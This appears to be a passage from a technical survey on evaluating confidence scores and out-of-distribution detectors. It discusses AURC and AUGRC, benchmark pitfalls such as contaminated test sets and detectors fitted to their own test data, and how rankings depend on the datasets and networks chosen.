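The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the last column, 0.186, and a lower value is better. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) proposed it as a measure of confidence scores. The paper's example is a CIFAR-100 classifier that is wrong on about 29% of all test images, but on only 6% of the half on which it is most confident.

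No score could bring the AURC of this classifier down to zero, because at full coverage the system has to accept every error. The best possible score puts all the errors last. If the classifier's overall error rate is $r$, the selective risk is then zero up to a coverage of $1-r$ and $1-(1-r)/c$ at any higher coverage $c$, which gives an area of about

$$\text{AURC}^* = r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

For the CIFAR-100 classifier, the best possible AURC is 0.048. Geifman and colleagues subtract this value from the actual AURC and call the difference the excess AURC. With only six answers, the best AURC is easier to compute directly. It is 0.089 when the two errors are ranked last, so the excess is 0.097.

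TNR at 5% FNR is the share of a classifier's errors that a detector catches when it rejects 5% of the correct answers. Selective risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which matters to someone who acts on those answers. AURC averages selective risk over all coverages, so it can be used to compare two systems with different classifiers. Excess AURC is meant to measure how much a better confidence score could still lower one classifier's AURC.

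That last purpose makes excess AURC unsuitable for comparing classifiers. When Ding and colleagues turned the 300 least confident correct answers of their DenseNet into errors, the AURC rose from 0.0044 to 0.0061, as it should. But the best possible AURC rose even more, so the excess fell from about 0.0033 to 0.0030, and the damaged network scored better than the original, as it did with AUROC.

Even for one classifier, the ideal curve may be unattainable. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study the gap between the actual and ideal curves at each coverage. If an image is so ambiguous that its label is partly a matter of chance, no score can determine whether the classifier got it right. They attribute the gap to this kind of noise, the limits of the classifier, poor ranking, the finite sample, and practical problems such as a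 change in the data. Of these causes, only poor ranking is due to the confidence score.

### The benchmark that adopted AURC

Jaeger and colleagues chose AURC as the main measure for their benchmark, FD-Shifts, because many confidence methods change the classifier and AURC counts that effect. They compared the following scores:

- the maximum softmax probability, the entropy of the softmax output, and the largest logit;
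- several scores based on Monte Carlo dropout;
- ConfidNet, an additional network that learns to estimate the probability given to the true class;
- DeepGamblers, which trains the classifier to hold back part of its bet when unsure, and a related method by DeVries and Taylor that learns a confidence score during training;
- the Mahalanobis distance, computed with a vision transformer (ViT), a newer type of network than the convolutional ones used for the other scores. (They also ran the softmax, logit and dropout scores on the ViT, for a fair comparison.)

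The six datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, camera-trap photographs of wildlife, microscope images of tissue, and a set of ImageNet photographs. Besides ordinary test images, the benchmark included images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes (such as a breed of ape missing from the training data), and entirely new classes.

No published method beat the softmax baseline across this range. The maximum softmax probability, either plain or averaged over dropout runs, was best or close to best on all the ordinary test sets and on all the altered data except new classes. Methods from OOD research had an advantage only on new classes, mostly when these differed plainly from the training images. The results for the ViT trained on CIFAR-100 are typical, with AURC multiplied by 1,000:

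| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-100 images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Unfamiliar subtypes | 70.0 | 158 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than the dropout version of the softmax score on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but dropout made the classifier more accurate. AUROC alone therefore couldn't determine which method was better overall, so the two were also compared by AURC, for which lower is better. On CIFAR-100, the AURC was 0.067 with dropout and 0.073 with ConfidNet, so dropout's gain in accuracy outweighed ConfidNet's better ranking.

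The benchmark revealed a numerical problem that had lowered the baseline's scores. Softmax outputs are usually stored with 32 bits, which rounds very confident outputs to exactly 1. On CIFAR-10, 82% of the ViT's outputs were rounded this way and became tied. With 64 bits, the AUROC rose from 86% to 95% and the AURC fell from 0.0035 to 0.00095, although the network and its answers were the same. A new method may therefore beat a 32-bit softmax baseline only because of the baseline's rounding errors.

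### How one confident error can dominate AURC

Suppose another score ranks the same six answers with the errors in fourth and fifth place instead of third and sixth. Both scores put two of the eight pairs in the wrong order, so both have an AUROC of 75%. But the AURC is 0.164 for the new score and 0.186 for the old one. AURC penalizes the old score because its first error comes early, when the system has kept few answers and one error makes up a large share of them.

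Traub, Bungert and colleagues, including Jaeger, identified this as a serious flaw in the measure that FD-Shifts had adopted (*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, 2024). They found a case on CIFAR-10 in which DeepGamblers had a more accurate classifier and a better ranking than an entropy score based on dropout, but a worse AURC. A few very confident errors among its 446 caused the worse score. Those images were ambiguous or mislabeled, so the classifier may not have been at fault.

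Their alternative replaces selective risk with generalized risk, which divides the number of errors kept by the number of all inputs, not just those kept. In the original six-answer table, generalized risk is 0, 0, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/6 as the number of answers kept rises from one to six. The AUGRC is the area under the curve that starts at zero and joins these points with straight lines. It is 0.111 for both rankings of the six answers.

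Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, give a formula that makes the difference between the two measures easy to see. Let $G$ be the share of inputs with lower confidence than a given error. In a large sample, AURC gives that error a weight of $-\ln(1-G)$, while its weight in AUGRC is simply $G$. Each measure is the sum of the errors' weights divided by the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, the weights are:

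| Place of the error, from most confident | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 9.8 | 1.0 |
| 100th | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 5,000th | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 9,500th | 0.05 | 0.05 |

An error on the most confident prediction adds 0.00098 to the AURC. The convolutional networks in FD-Shifts had AURCs of about 0.005 to 0.006 on CIFAR-10, so a single mislabelled image in that position could account for nearly a fifth of the total. The same error would add only 0.0001 to the AUGRC.

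AURC's weights are defensible for a system that answers only the few inputs it is most confident about, because each error is then a large share of its answers. But AURC gives coverages below 10% the same total weight as coverages above 90%, and few systems would be worth running if they rejected 90% of their inputs.

### AUGRC, accuracy and AUROC

For ordinary right-or-wrong errors, AUGRC follows from the classifier's accuracy and the detector's AUROC:

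$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

To see why, draw two inputs at random and use the score of the first as the threshold. AUGRC is the probability that the second is an error and the detector keeps it. The second input is an error with probability $1-\text{acc}$. If the first is a correct answer, which has probability $\text{acc}$, the error scores higher with probability $1-\text{AUROC}$. This gives the first term. If the first is also an error, the second scores higher half of the time, which gives the other term. (Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the probability that two random inputs are either both errors or an error and a correct answer in the wrong order. That probability is actually twice the AUGRC, because it doesn't matter there which input comes first.)

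The second term is the AUGRC of a perfect ranking, and the first is what imperfect ranking adds. Higher accuracy and higher AUROC both always lower the total. Take two systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| AUROC | 85% | 90% |
| First term | 0.15 · 0.95 · 0.05 = 0.0071 | 0.10 · 0.90 · 0.10 = 0.0090 |
| Second term | ½ · 0.05² = 0.0013 | ½ · 0.10² = 0.0050 |
| AUGRC | 0.0084 | 0.0140 |

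B is the worse system even though it ranks its answers better, and it would need an AUROC of about 96% to match A. In the normal model with equal spreads, B also has the higher TNR at 5% FNR, 57% compared with 43%. But if both systems reject the 20% of inputs they are least sure of, 2.9% of B's remaining answers are wrong, compared with 1.9% of A's.

Traub and colleagues recalculated the FD-Shifts results to see how much the choice between AURC and AUGRC matters. They ranked 13 scores on each of the six datasets, using 500 random resamples of the test data to make sure the rankings were stable. The three best scores, or their order, differed between the two metrics on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the DeepGamblers score moved from eighth to third.

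The rankings change less at the top. On the unaltered test sets, at least one score ranked first under both measures for every dataset, so someone who only wanted a winner could have used either. Some of the larger changes arose partly because the researchers chose each method's settings separately for each measure, so the two rankings sometimes compared different networks. For example, one variant of DeepGamblers rose from seventh to second on ImageNet, but when both measures ranked the same networks, it fell from first to second.

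The main conclusion of FD-Shifts still holds when methods are scored with AUGRC instead. No method consistently beat the maximum softmax probability, although averaging this probability over dropout runs helped in most settings.

### Users with a fixed budget

Like AUROC, AURC and AUGRC average over thresholds that a given user will never choose. Suppose a third system, C, has an accuracy of only 80% but ranks every error below every correct answer. Its AUGRC is 0.020, the worst of the three. A clinic whose staff can check 20% of the images should still choose C, because none of the accepted answers would be wrong. C would be a poor choice for a clinic that can check only 5%, because about 16% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

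The same conflict can arise between less extreme systems. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a rejection policy that does better than its rival at coverages of 50% to 70% but worse at 80%. This policy has the better area, although someone who plans to answer 80% of the inputs should prefer the rival.

Jaeger and colleagues accept that a single operating point, or a limited range of coverages, might suit some uses better than the full AURC. Traub and colleagues likewise suggest a partial AUGRC when some coverages are irrelevant. It is simpler to report both the full area and the risk at several coverages. Gogulapati gives the AURC together with the selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, so readers can use the figure for the coverage closest to the one they need.

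A combined figure also doesn't show whether an improvement came from the classifier or the detector, so a developer can't tell which to work on. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), which pairs a large network with a small "sidekick", reports better AURCs but notes that the measure mixes accuracy with the quality of the confidence score. The researchers therefore also tested a version in which the sidekick affects only the confidence score. Reporting accuracy and AUROC beside the AUGRC also separates the two effects, and readers can use the formula to check the three figures against each other.

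Measures for a fixed budget are older than AURC. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, proposed three, each calculated for a given share of rejected inputs. The values here are for the familiar detector that rejects 475 of 9,500 correct answers and 250 of 500 errors:

- Nonrejected accuracy is the accuracy among the answers kept, which is 1 minus the selective risk: 97.3%.
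- Classification quality is the share of inputs on which the detector makes the right decision: 92.75%. This is the detection accuracy of the first section, with the same weakness.
- Rejection quality is the ratio of wrong to correct answers among the rejected inputs, divided by the same ratio among all inputs: (250/475) / (500/9,500) = 10. This is the factor TNR/FNR from the last section.

Condessa and colleagues also worked out when one detector beats another on the same classifier however bad a rejection is compared with an error, provided it is never worse. This is possible if both detectors reject the same number of inputs, keep the same number of correct answers, or keep the same number of errors. In other cases, the better choice usually depends on how bad a rejection is compared with an error. Suppose a stricter detector rejected 2,000 inputs instead of 725 and let through 100 errors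 instead of 250. It would prevent 150 errors with 1,275 extra rejections, which is worthwhile only if a rejection is less than 12% as bad as an error.

### Unequal errors and unfamiliar inputs

In most published results, AURC and AUGRC count every error the same. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *UtilityBench* that a wrong medication dose does more harm than a wrong answer to an algebra exercise. In their scheme, a correct answer gains 1, a wrong one loses an amount $L$ that depends on the question, and refusing an answerable question loses a fixed amount $C$. A model should answer if its chance of being right is at least $(L-C)/(1+L)$. With $C=2$, that is 67% for a question with $L=8$ and 86% for one with $L=20$. Their measure, UtilityAUC, averages the gains and losses over all coverages and rescales them so that the best possible system gets 1.

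Among 20 language models, GPT-5.6 Sol answered the most answerable questions correctly, 75%, but had a UtilityAUC of only 0.73. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62% correctly and had the highest UtilityAUC, 0.82. This is weak evidence about confidence scores, because the only score used was whether a model answered or refused. Half of the 15,000 questions also had no proper answer, and Gemini declined 92% of those, compared with 62% for GPT. Language models judged how serious each error would be, though people checked some of the judgments. The definitions of AURC and AUGRC allow errors of different sizes, so a user who knows how serious each error is can account for that without a new measure.

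*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha et al., 2026) extends AURC to systems with two scores, one for detecting OOD inputs and one for detecting misclassifications. The system accepts an input only if both scores pass their thresholds, and every accepted OOD input counts as an error. Many pairs of thresholds give the same coverage, so the new measure, DS-AURC, uses the pair with the lowest risk. Choosing that pair requires the test labels, so the result is a best case. Adding a second score can never worsen DS-AURC, even if the score is useless, because the system can always set that score's threshold low enough to accept everything.

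### Calculating the areas from limited data

As with the TNR, small differences in calculation can affect the result. If two answers have the same score, their order in the file can change the AURC, so Gogulapati averages over all possible orders of tied answers. For AUGRC, some programs average the generalized risk after each answer instead of joining the points with straight lines. Kuboyama (2026) shows in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* that averaging adds the error rate divided by twice the number of inputs, which raises the AUGRC of the six answers from 0.111 to 0.139. With 10,000 inputs the difference is tiny, but it can still reverse a close comparison between classifiers with different error rates.

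AURC calculated from a sample is also slightly biased, because an error's rank in the sample only approximates its rank among all possible inputs. Zhou and colleagues prove that the usual calculation still approaches the true value as the sample grows. They also tested SELE, a simpler substitute that others had proposed for training, on samples of 8 to 1,024 inputs. SELE underestimated AURC, and doubling it, as its inventors suggest, usually gave an overestimate.

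Choosing between two classifiers by AUGRC can require many more labelled inputs than choosing by accuracy. When both give the same answer to an input, its label can't affect which is more accurate, but it can affect which has the lower AUGRC, because one may be more confident than the other in the same wrong answer. Kuboyama made 108 comparisons on nine datasets. Labelling only the inputs on which the classifiers disagreed was always enough to determine which was most accurate, but never which had the lowest AUGRC. In 96 of the comparisons, no selection of 20% of the labels would have been enough to determine the lowest AUGRC, and the smallest sufficient selection averaged 56–57% of the data.

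## Out-of-distribution detection: how the choice of test dataset changes the figure

Researchers can test all OOD detectors on the same OOD images, whereas they test each misclassification detector on its own classifier's errors. But no dataset can represent everything that a classifier never learned to label, so they pick a few that are easy to obtain, such as pictures of house numbers or textures. Their choice can shift a detector's TNR at 5% FNR by tens of percentage points and change which of two detectors scores higher.

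### Two detectors on three datasets

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two detectors, ODIN and SNGP, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. They ran ODIN on a network published by ODIN's inventors. SNGP is a network trained to keep dissimilar images far apart in its internal representation, with a last layer that becomes less certain far from the training data. They set each detector's threshold once, to reject 5% of CIFAR-10 images, and then tried three OOD datasets: TinyImageNet (small photographs of objects), LSUN (scenes) and SVHN (house numbers). Their paper counts OOD images as positive, so the TNRs here are 1 minus its false negative rates.

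| OOD images | ODIN | SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 95.7% | 85.9% |
| LSUN | 88.6% | 95.0% |
| SVHN | 49.1% | 95.1% |
| Average of all three | 77.8% | 92.0% |
| Average without SVHN | 92.2% | 90.4% |

ODIN leads SNGP by ten points on TinyImageNet but trails it by 46 on SVHN, so a paper that tested on only one of these datasets could favor either method. The average also depends on the choice of datasets, because SNGP leads by 14 points with SVHN included and trails by about two without it.

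The paper also gives a threshold at which ODIN rejects 4.4% of CIFAR-10 images and misses 4.4% of LSUN images, but the 4.4% is probably a misprint. If it were right, ODIN's TNR at 5% FNR on LSUN would be at least 95.6%, and ODIN would beat SNGP there too. However, the AUROC for this pair of datasets is 97.9%, which corresponds to a TNR of 89% in the normal model with equal spreads.

Older results vary just as much. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, the Mahalanobis method rejected twice as many scene photographs as ODIN, but a method that does better on one pair of datasets may not do better on another. In *No true state-of-the-art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared detection methods on 16 pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets and found that none was consistently best.

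The figure also depends on how results are averaged across datasets. OpenOOD's five OOD datasets for ImageNet contain about 88,000 images, and 56% of them come from a single dataset, SSB-hard. Pooling all the images would therefore mostly measure performance on SSB-hard. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, give every dataset the same weight. They note that averaging within groups of similar datasets and then across the groups would change their CIFAR-100 results by more than one point of AUROC. None of these averages predicts performance in use unless future OOD inputs arrive in the proportions that the average assumes.

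### In-distribution objects in the OOD images

Some OOD test sets contain many images that aren't OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked at 400 random images from each of the datasets commonly used to test detectors for ImageNet classifiers. They counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even in the background.

| OOD dataset | Share of images that are really ID |
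|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the classes overlap. For example, Places, a collection of scenes, has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet has a class "hay". Other images contain an ID object by accident, such as a plate beside a table knife or a zebra among pictures of striped textures.

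A simple formula shows how much this can distort a result. Let $c$ be the share of the OOD test set that is really ID. The detector rejects the genuine OOD images, a share of $1-c$, at its true TNR. If the other images score like ordinary ID images, it rejects 5% of them, because the threshold rejects 5% of ID images. So

$$\text{measured TNR} = (1-c)\cdot\text{TNR} + c\cdot 5\%$$

With $c$ = 50%, a detector with a true TNR of 90% appears to have 47.5%, and a perfect one appears to have 52.5%. The formula also multiplies the difference between two detectors by $1-c$, so a lead of 10 points would look like a lead of 5.

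Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect by removing the ID images from their samples. These are the TNRs for a vision transformer with two scores:

| Dataset | Score | With ID images | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Maximum softmax probability | 40.5% | 60.1% |
| Places | Mahalanobis distance | 41.7% | 68.0% |
| Species | Maximum softmax probability | 33.8% | 59.3% |
| Species | Mahalanobis distance | 50.5% | 83.7% |

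On Places, the two scores looked almost equally good until the ID images were removed. But the distortion is smaller than the formula predicts. For the Mahalanobis distance on Species, the formula predicts a change from 83.7% to 38.8%, but the measured value was 50.5%. By calculation from the four rows, the detectors rejected roughly 15% to 27% of the contaminating images instead of 5%. Many of these images show the ID object only partly or in the background, so they probably get lower scores than ordinary ImageNet photographs.

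Contamination can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose that half of a test set is really ID. Detector A rejects 90% of the genuine OOD images and 5% of the ID images, so its measured TNR is 47.5%. Detector B rejects only 75% of the genuine OOD images, but it also rejects 30% of the ID images because it misses the ID objects in them, so its measured TNR is 52.5%. Bitterwolf and colleagues give a real example, a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. "Orange" is an ImageNet class, and the vision transformer correctly identified the oranges with high confidence, which counted as a mistake. An older network, ResNet-50, classified the animal as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, and the resulting rejection counted as a success.

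To fix this, they built a new test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image, with a network's five most likely ImageNet classes shown beside it as a reminder, and discarded all doubtful cases. For one vision transformer, the best method on the older datasets was ViM, which combines the logits with a measure of how far the network's internal representation of an image departs from the usual patterns of the training data. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis distance came first, and a variant of it rose from sixth place to second. Contamination may not be the only reason for these changes, because NINCO also has different subjects from the older datasets. The before-and-after comparison on Places and Species is therefore better evidence of the effect of contamination.

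Even on a clean dataset, a detector's TNR can vary widely between classes, which the average doesn't show. The best detector on NINCO averaged a TNR of 72.5% over the 64 classes, but it rejected only 2% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier tended to label as sea lions, and 16% of the doughnuts, which it tended to label as bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the result for every class, so that readers can look up the kinds of input that matter to them.

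### Recognizing where an image came from

An OOD dataset usually differs from the ID data in more than what the images show. CIFAR-10 images measure 32 by 32 pixels, so researchers have to shrink photographs from other collections to match, and the resizing method can leave edges smoother or more jagged than those in CIFAR-10. The photographs may also come from other cameras or websites. A detector that responds to these differences will get a high TNR on that dataset, but it may miss an unfamiliar object photographed in the same way as the training images.

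Medical images are well suited to testing for this, because researchers often know which scanner and hospital they came from. In OpenMIBOOD, Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on three medical tasks with 14 datasets. In one task, a classifier labels cells in microscope images of tumours as dividing, only appearing to divide, or neither. The best detector was Lee and colleagues' full Mahalanobis method, which combines distances from many layers of the network. It detected a change of scanner better than a change of tumour type, with an average AUROC of 99.2% on images that differed from the ID data mainly in the scanner and 91.8% on other types of tumour.

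Two of the tumour datasets show this more directly. The method almost perfectly separated the ID data from a dataset that came from another species, institution and scanner. It did far worse on a dataset of a different human tumour from the same institution and scanner. Gutbrod and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's early layers, which respond to simple features such as edges and colours. A version of the method that uses only the last layer before classification had an AUROC of 63.2% on the other types of tumour and 58.6% on the other scanners.

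A high AUROC that depends on differences between scanners is poor evidence that the detector would notice a new disease in the user's own hospital. Some users do want a warning about a new scanner, and the next section discusses whether a detector should give one.

Careful preparation of the data can remove some of these clues. Gutbrod and colleagues cropped the black borders from recordings of operations because a detector could have used them to identify the dataset. They also turned one scanner's brain images to match the orientation of the others. They could not remove every difference between hospitals, but for the tumours they compared results with and without a change of scanner, which shows how much the remaining differences matter.

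### Fitting a detector on the datasets that test it

A detector can also learn to recognize a particular dataset if it is fitted on images from that dataset. ODIN's settings were chosen using such images, and the full Mahalanobis method learns a weight for each layer from ID and OOD examples. Developers usually fit a detector on some images from an OOD dataset and test it on others. This prevents it from succeeding by memorizing individual images, but it can still learn what that dataset looks like.

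Lee and Kang measured the difference. They fitted each score twice and tested it on the same images both times. In the first case the fit used other images from the OOD dataset in the test, and in the second it used only images from the benchmark's remaining OOD datasets. They did this with eleven networks and five OOD datasets for ImageNet, and with six kinds of network and six OOD datasets for CIFAR-100. The table gives average TNRs at 5% FNR for four scores:

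| What the fit used | ImageNet: same dataset | ImageNet: other datasets | CIFAR-100: same dataset | CIFAR-100: other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a fixed formula) | 58% | 58% | 27% | 27% |
| 13 summary measures, linear fit | 67% | 61% | 36% | 25% |
| 13 summary measures, small neural network | 71% | 61% | 44% | 24% |
| The network's whole internal description, linear fit | 95% | 65% | 74% | 20% |

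The fixed formula compares an image's distance from the nearest class average with the variation in its distances from all the class averages. On CIFAR-100, the most flexible fit in the table appears to raise the TNR from 27% to 74%. On an unseen OOD dataset, it rejects only 20% of the images, so the fixed formula would have been better. On ImageNet, the same fit does improve the TNR on unseen datasets, but by about 6 points instead of 37.

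Lee and Kang found that the number of fitted parameters matters less than whether the score can use information about which class an image resembles. House numbers, for instance, might mostly resemble a few particular classes. A score that uses the distance to each named class can learn to reject images close to those classes, which would catch house numbers but perhaps not textures. To test this, they fitted one score on the distances to all the classes and another on the same distances sorted by size, which hides the class each distance belongs to. Testing on the OOD dataset used for fitting overstated the AUROC by 8.3 percentage points on ImageNet and 16.8 on CIFAR-100 with unsorted distances, and by 3.1 and 6.8 with sorted distances.

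For a linear score, geometry explains the gap. Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the average internal description of OOD dataset $t$ and that of the ID data, in units that account for the spread of the descriptions. A fit on dataset $t$ points along $\Delta_t$ and separates the two averages by its full length, $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert$. A fit on other datasets points in their average direction, at an angle $\theta_t$ to $\Delta_t$, and achieves only $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\cos\theta_t$. The loss is

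$$\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

On ImageNet, the average cosine was 0.42 for scores that could use class identity and 0.91 for those that couldn't. In the normal model with equal spreads, when $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert = 3$, a fit on the right dataset has a TNR of 91% at 5% FNR. A fit on other datasets has a TNR of 86% if the cosine is 0.91, but only 35% if it is 0.42. Across 274 combinations of scores and networks, the predicted and measured losses had a rank correlation of 0.97.

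Lee and Kang found no overstatement when they used OOD data to choose a single constant, on the dataset that OpenOOD sets aside for the purpose. Fitting on more varied data also reduces the overstatement. With the unsorted distances on ImageNet, it fell from 13.7 points when they fitted on one other OOD dataset to 8.3 with four, and it was still falling. They tried only linear fits and small neural networks, so other ways of fitting could behave differently.

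The results give a second reason to be cautious about the leading method in OpenMIBOOD. Gutbrod and colleagues fitted the detectors on held-out images from the same near-OOD datasets they used for testing. The method's layer weights could therefore favour features that identify those datasets, and nobody has measured how much of its lead would remain on other datasets.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Benchmarks often sort OOD datasets into near-OOD sets, which resemble the ID data closely, and far-OOD sets, which differ from it plainly. In OpenOOD, the near sets for CIFAR-100 are CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and the far sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Lee and Kang's results for three scores, converted to TNRs at 5% FNR, show why one average can't replace the two groups:

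| Score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 21% | 16% | 27% | 46% |
| Largest logit | 22% | 18% | 29% | 50% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 18% | 31% | 36% | 66% |

Mahalanobis++ is a newer version of the Mahalanobis distance that first scales every internal description to the same length. On CIFAR-100, the largest logit is the best of the three on near sets, and Mahalanobis++ is clearly the best on far sets. An equal average over all six sets favours Mahalanobis++ because four of them are far and two are near.

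The ImageNet columns look more orderly, but part of the gap between near and far may come from contamination. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that 41.6% of the images in SSB-hard, one of the two near sets, are ID. By the formula, a perfect detector would score only about 60% on that set.

Far datasets can also be harder to detect than near ones. On CIFAR-100, the softmax score rejected fewer far images than near ones, although a person can easily tell a handwritten digit from a photograph of an animal. The same happened in OpenMIBOOD with a classifier of surgical instruments, where ViM had an AUROC of 81% on the near sets (other abdominal operations) but only 55% on the far sets (bowel polyps and eye surgery). The "near" and "far" labels describe how similar the images seem to people, and a network may use quite different features.

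Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the extreme case with artificial images, including plain black, white and grey ones like those a broken or covered camera might produce. With ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, ViM had a mean TNR of 58.5% on NINCO, compared with 52.8% for the maximum softmax probability. But ViM accepted all the black, white and grey images, while the softmax score rejected them all. An average that included many ordinary images would hide such a failure, so they suggest reporting how many of these tests a detector fails, counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of its images.

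Rankings can also change between ordinary photographs and medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues found that scores based on the network's internal features did best on the medical near-OOD sets, while scores based on its logits or probabilities did better in OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark. On the medical sets, the maximum softmax probability had an average AUROC of 53%, barely above guessing, compared with 81% for ViM. In one case, the classifier's average probability was 79% when it labelled ID images "grasper", but 94% when it wrongly gave that label to unfamiliar robotic instruments.

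The type of image may not fully explain the change in ranking. Lee and Kang found that Mahalanobis++ beat both logit-based scores on ImageNet too, but they used a newer version of the method and a different set of networks.

### The network under the detector

Bitterwolf and colleagues' results on NINCO show that a detector's performance can depend strongly on the network it is used with. With a vision transformer pretrained on a larger set of photographs, the Mahalanobis distance had a mean TNR of 72.5%, against 48.1% for the maximum softmax probability. With a ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than the maximum softmax probability, at 14.1% against 27.6%.

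Those two networks differ in design as well as training. To isolate the effect of training, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, kept the design fixed. They tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. They used eight OOD datasets, grouped as near, far, extreme (handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing) and artificial images.

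They then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained. The group of OOD data accounted for 34%. The combination of network and detector accounted for another 21%, more than the choice of network or detector alone. When they left out the near sets, on which most detectors do poorly, the combination's share rose to 33%. These percentages depend on the networks and datasets in the study, and a narrower range of training methods would probably reduce the combination's share.

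No detector consistently ranked first. SCALE had the best mean rank, 5.2 among the 21 detectors. It rescales the network's internal activations before calculating a score, and like several similar methods, it did best or nearly best on the original version of ResNet-50. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that such methods suit that version because their developers tested them on it. GRAM, which uses correlations between activations in many layers, had a worse mean rank, 6.5, but its results varied less between versions.

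More accurate classifiers weren't reliably better at OOD detection either. Averaged over all detectors, the AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. Testing a new detector on one network therefore can't show whether the detector itself is better or merely suits that network. Repeating the test with several training methods would help to distinguish the two.

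### Changing the in-distribution dataset

Two papers' TNRs aren't comparable when their ID datasets differ, even if they use the same OOD images, because the threshold depends on the least confident ID inputs. In the normal model, the detector Equal has ID scores with a mean of 2.326 and a spread of 1, and it detects 75% of OOD inputs. If a more varied ID dataset has the same mean but a spread of 1.5, the threshold has to drop from 0.68 to −0.14, and the TNR falls to 44%, although the OOD scores haven't changed.

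Changing the ID dataset normally means changing the classifier too, so the OOD scores also change. ODIN's TNR on scene photographs was 88.6% in Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' test with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, and 45.6% in Lee and colleagues' test with CIFAR-100. The difference could come from the larger number of classes, the different networks or ODIN's settings, and these two figures aren't enough to tell which. CIFAR-10 photographs themselves are ID inputs for the first classifier and near-OOD inputs for the second.

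An FNR of 5% can also mean very different losses for a detector's users, whatever its TNR. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a detector could reach this FNR by rejecting half of the images in one class and none in the others. The ImageNet validation set has 1,000 equally common classes, so a detector could reach it by rejecting every image in 50 classes and none in the others.

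## Which inputs the detector should keep: misclassified and shifted in-distribution inputs

At an FNR of 5%, an OOD detector rejects one in twenty ID inputs. The standard test counts these rejections equally, whether or not the classifier labelled the input correctly, but someone who relies on the classifier would usually want its wrong answers rejected. If only correctly classified ID inputs count as positives, the same scores give a different threshold and TNR, and sometimes a different detector performs best. A similar choice arises under covariate shift, where inputs look different (because of blur or a new scanner, for example) but their correct labels stay the same.

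### Two thresholds for one detector

A standard ResNet-50 labels about 76% of ImageNet's test images correctly, so it gets about 2,400 out of 10,000 wrong. Suppose a detector gives these 2,400 the lowest scores of all the ID images, and its false negative rate is fixed at 5%. If all 10,000 images are positives, the detector may reject 500, all of them errors. It keeps the other 1,900 errors and every OOD image that scores as high as they do. If only the 7,600 correctly classified images are positives, the detector may reject 380 of those, so the threshold can rise past all 2,400 errors. The detector then also rejects the OOD images that score between the two thresholds.

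Real scores overlap more. Suppose the scores of correct decisions are normally distributed around 2, and those of errors and OOD inputs around 0, all with a standard deviation of 1:

| Positives | Threshold | Correct decisions rejected | Errors rejected | OOD inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 ID images | −0.84 | 17 | 483 | 20% |
| The 7,600 correct decisions | 0.36 | 380 | 1,533 | 64% |

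With the higher threshold, the same detector more than triples its TNR on OOD inputs, but it also rejects 363 more correct decisions. Setting this threshold requires labelled ID data to determine which decisions were correct.

### Rewards for keeping wrong answers

Jaeger and colleagues object that in most papers on OOD detection, the stated purpose is to catch a classifier's wrong predictions, but the detector is graded by an outlier label that ignores those predictions. When a detector gives a low score to a misclassified ID image, the standard test counts this as a mistake, even though it is what the user wanted. They accept the outlier label for anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier.

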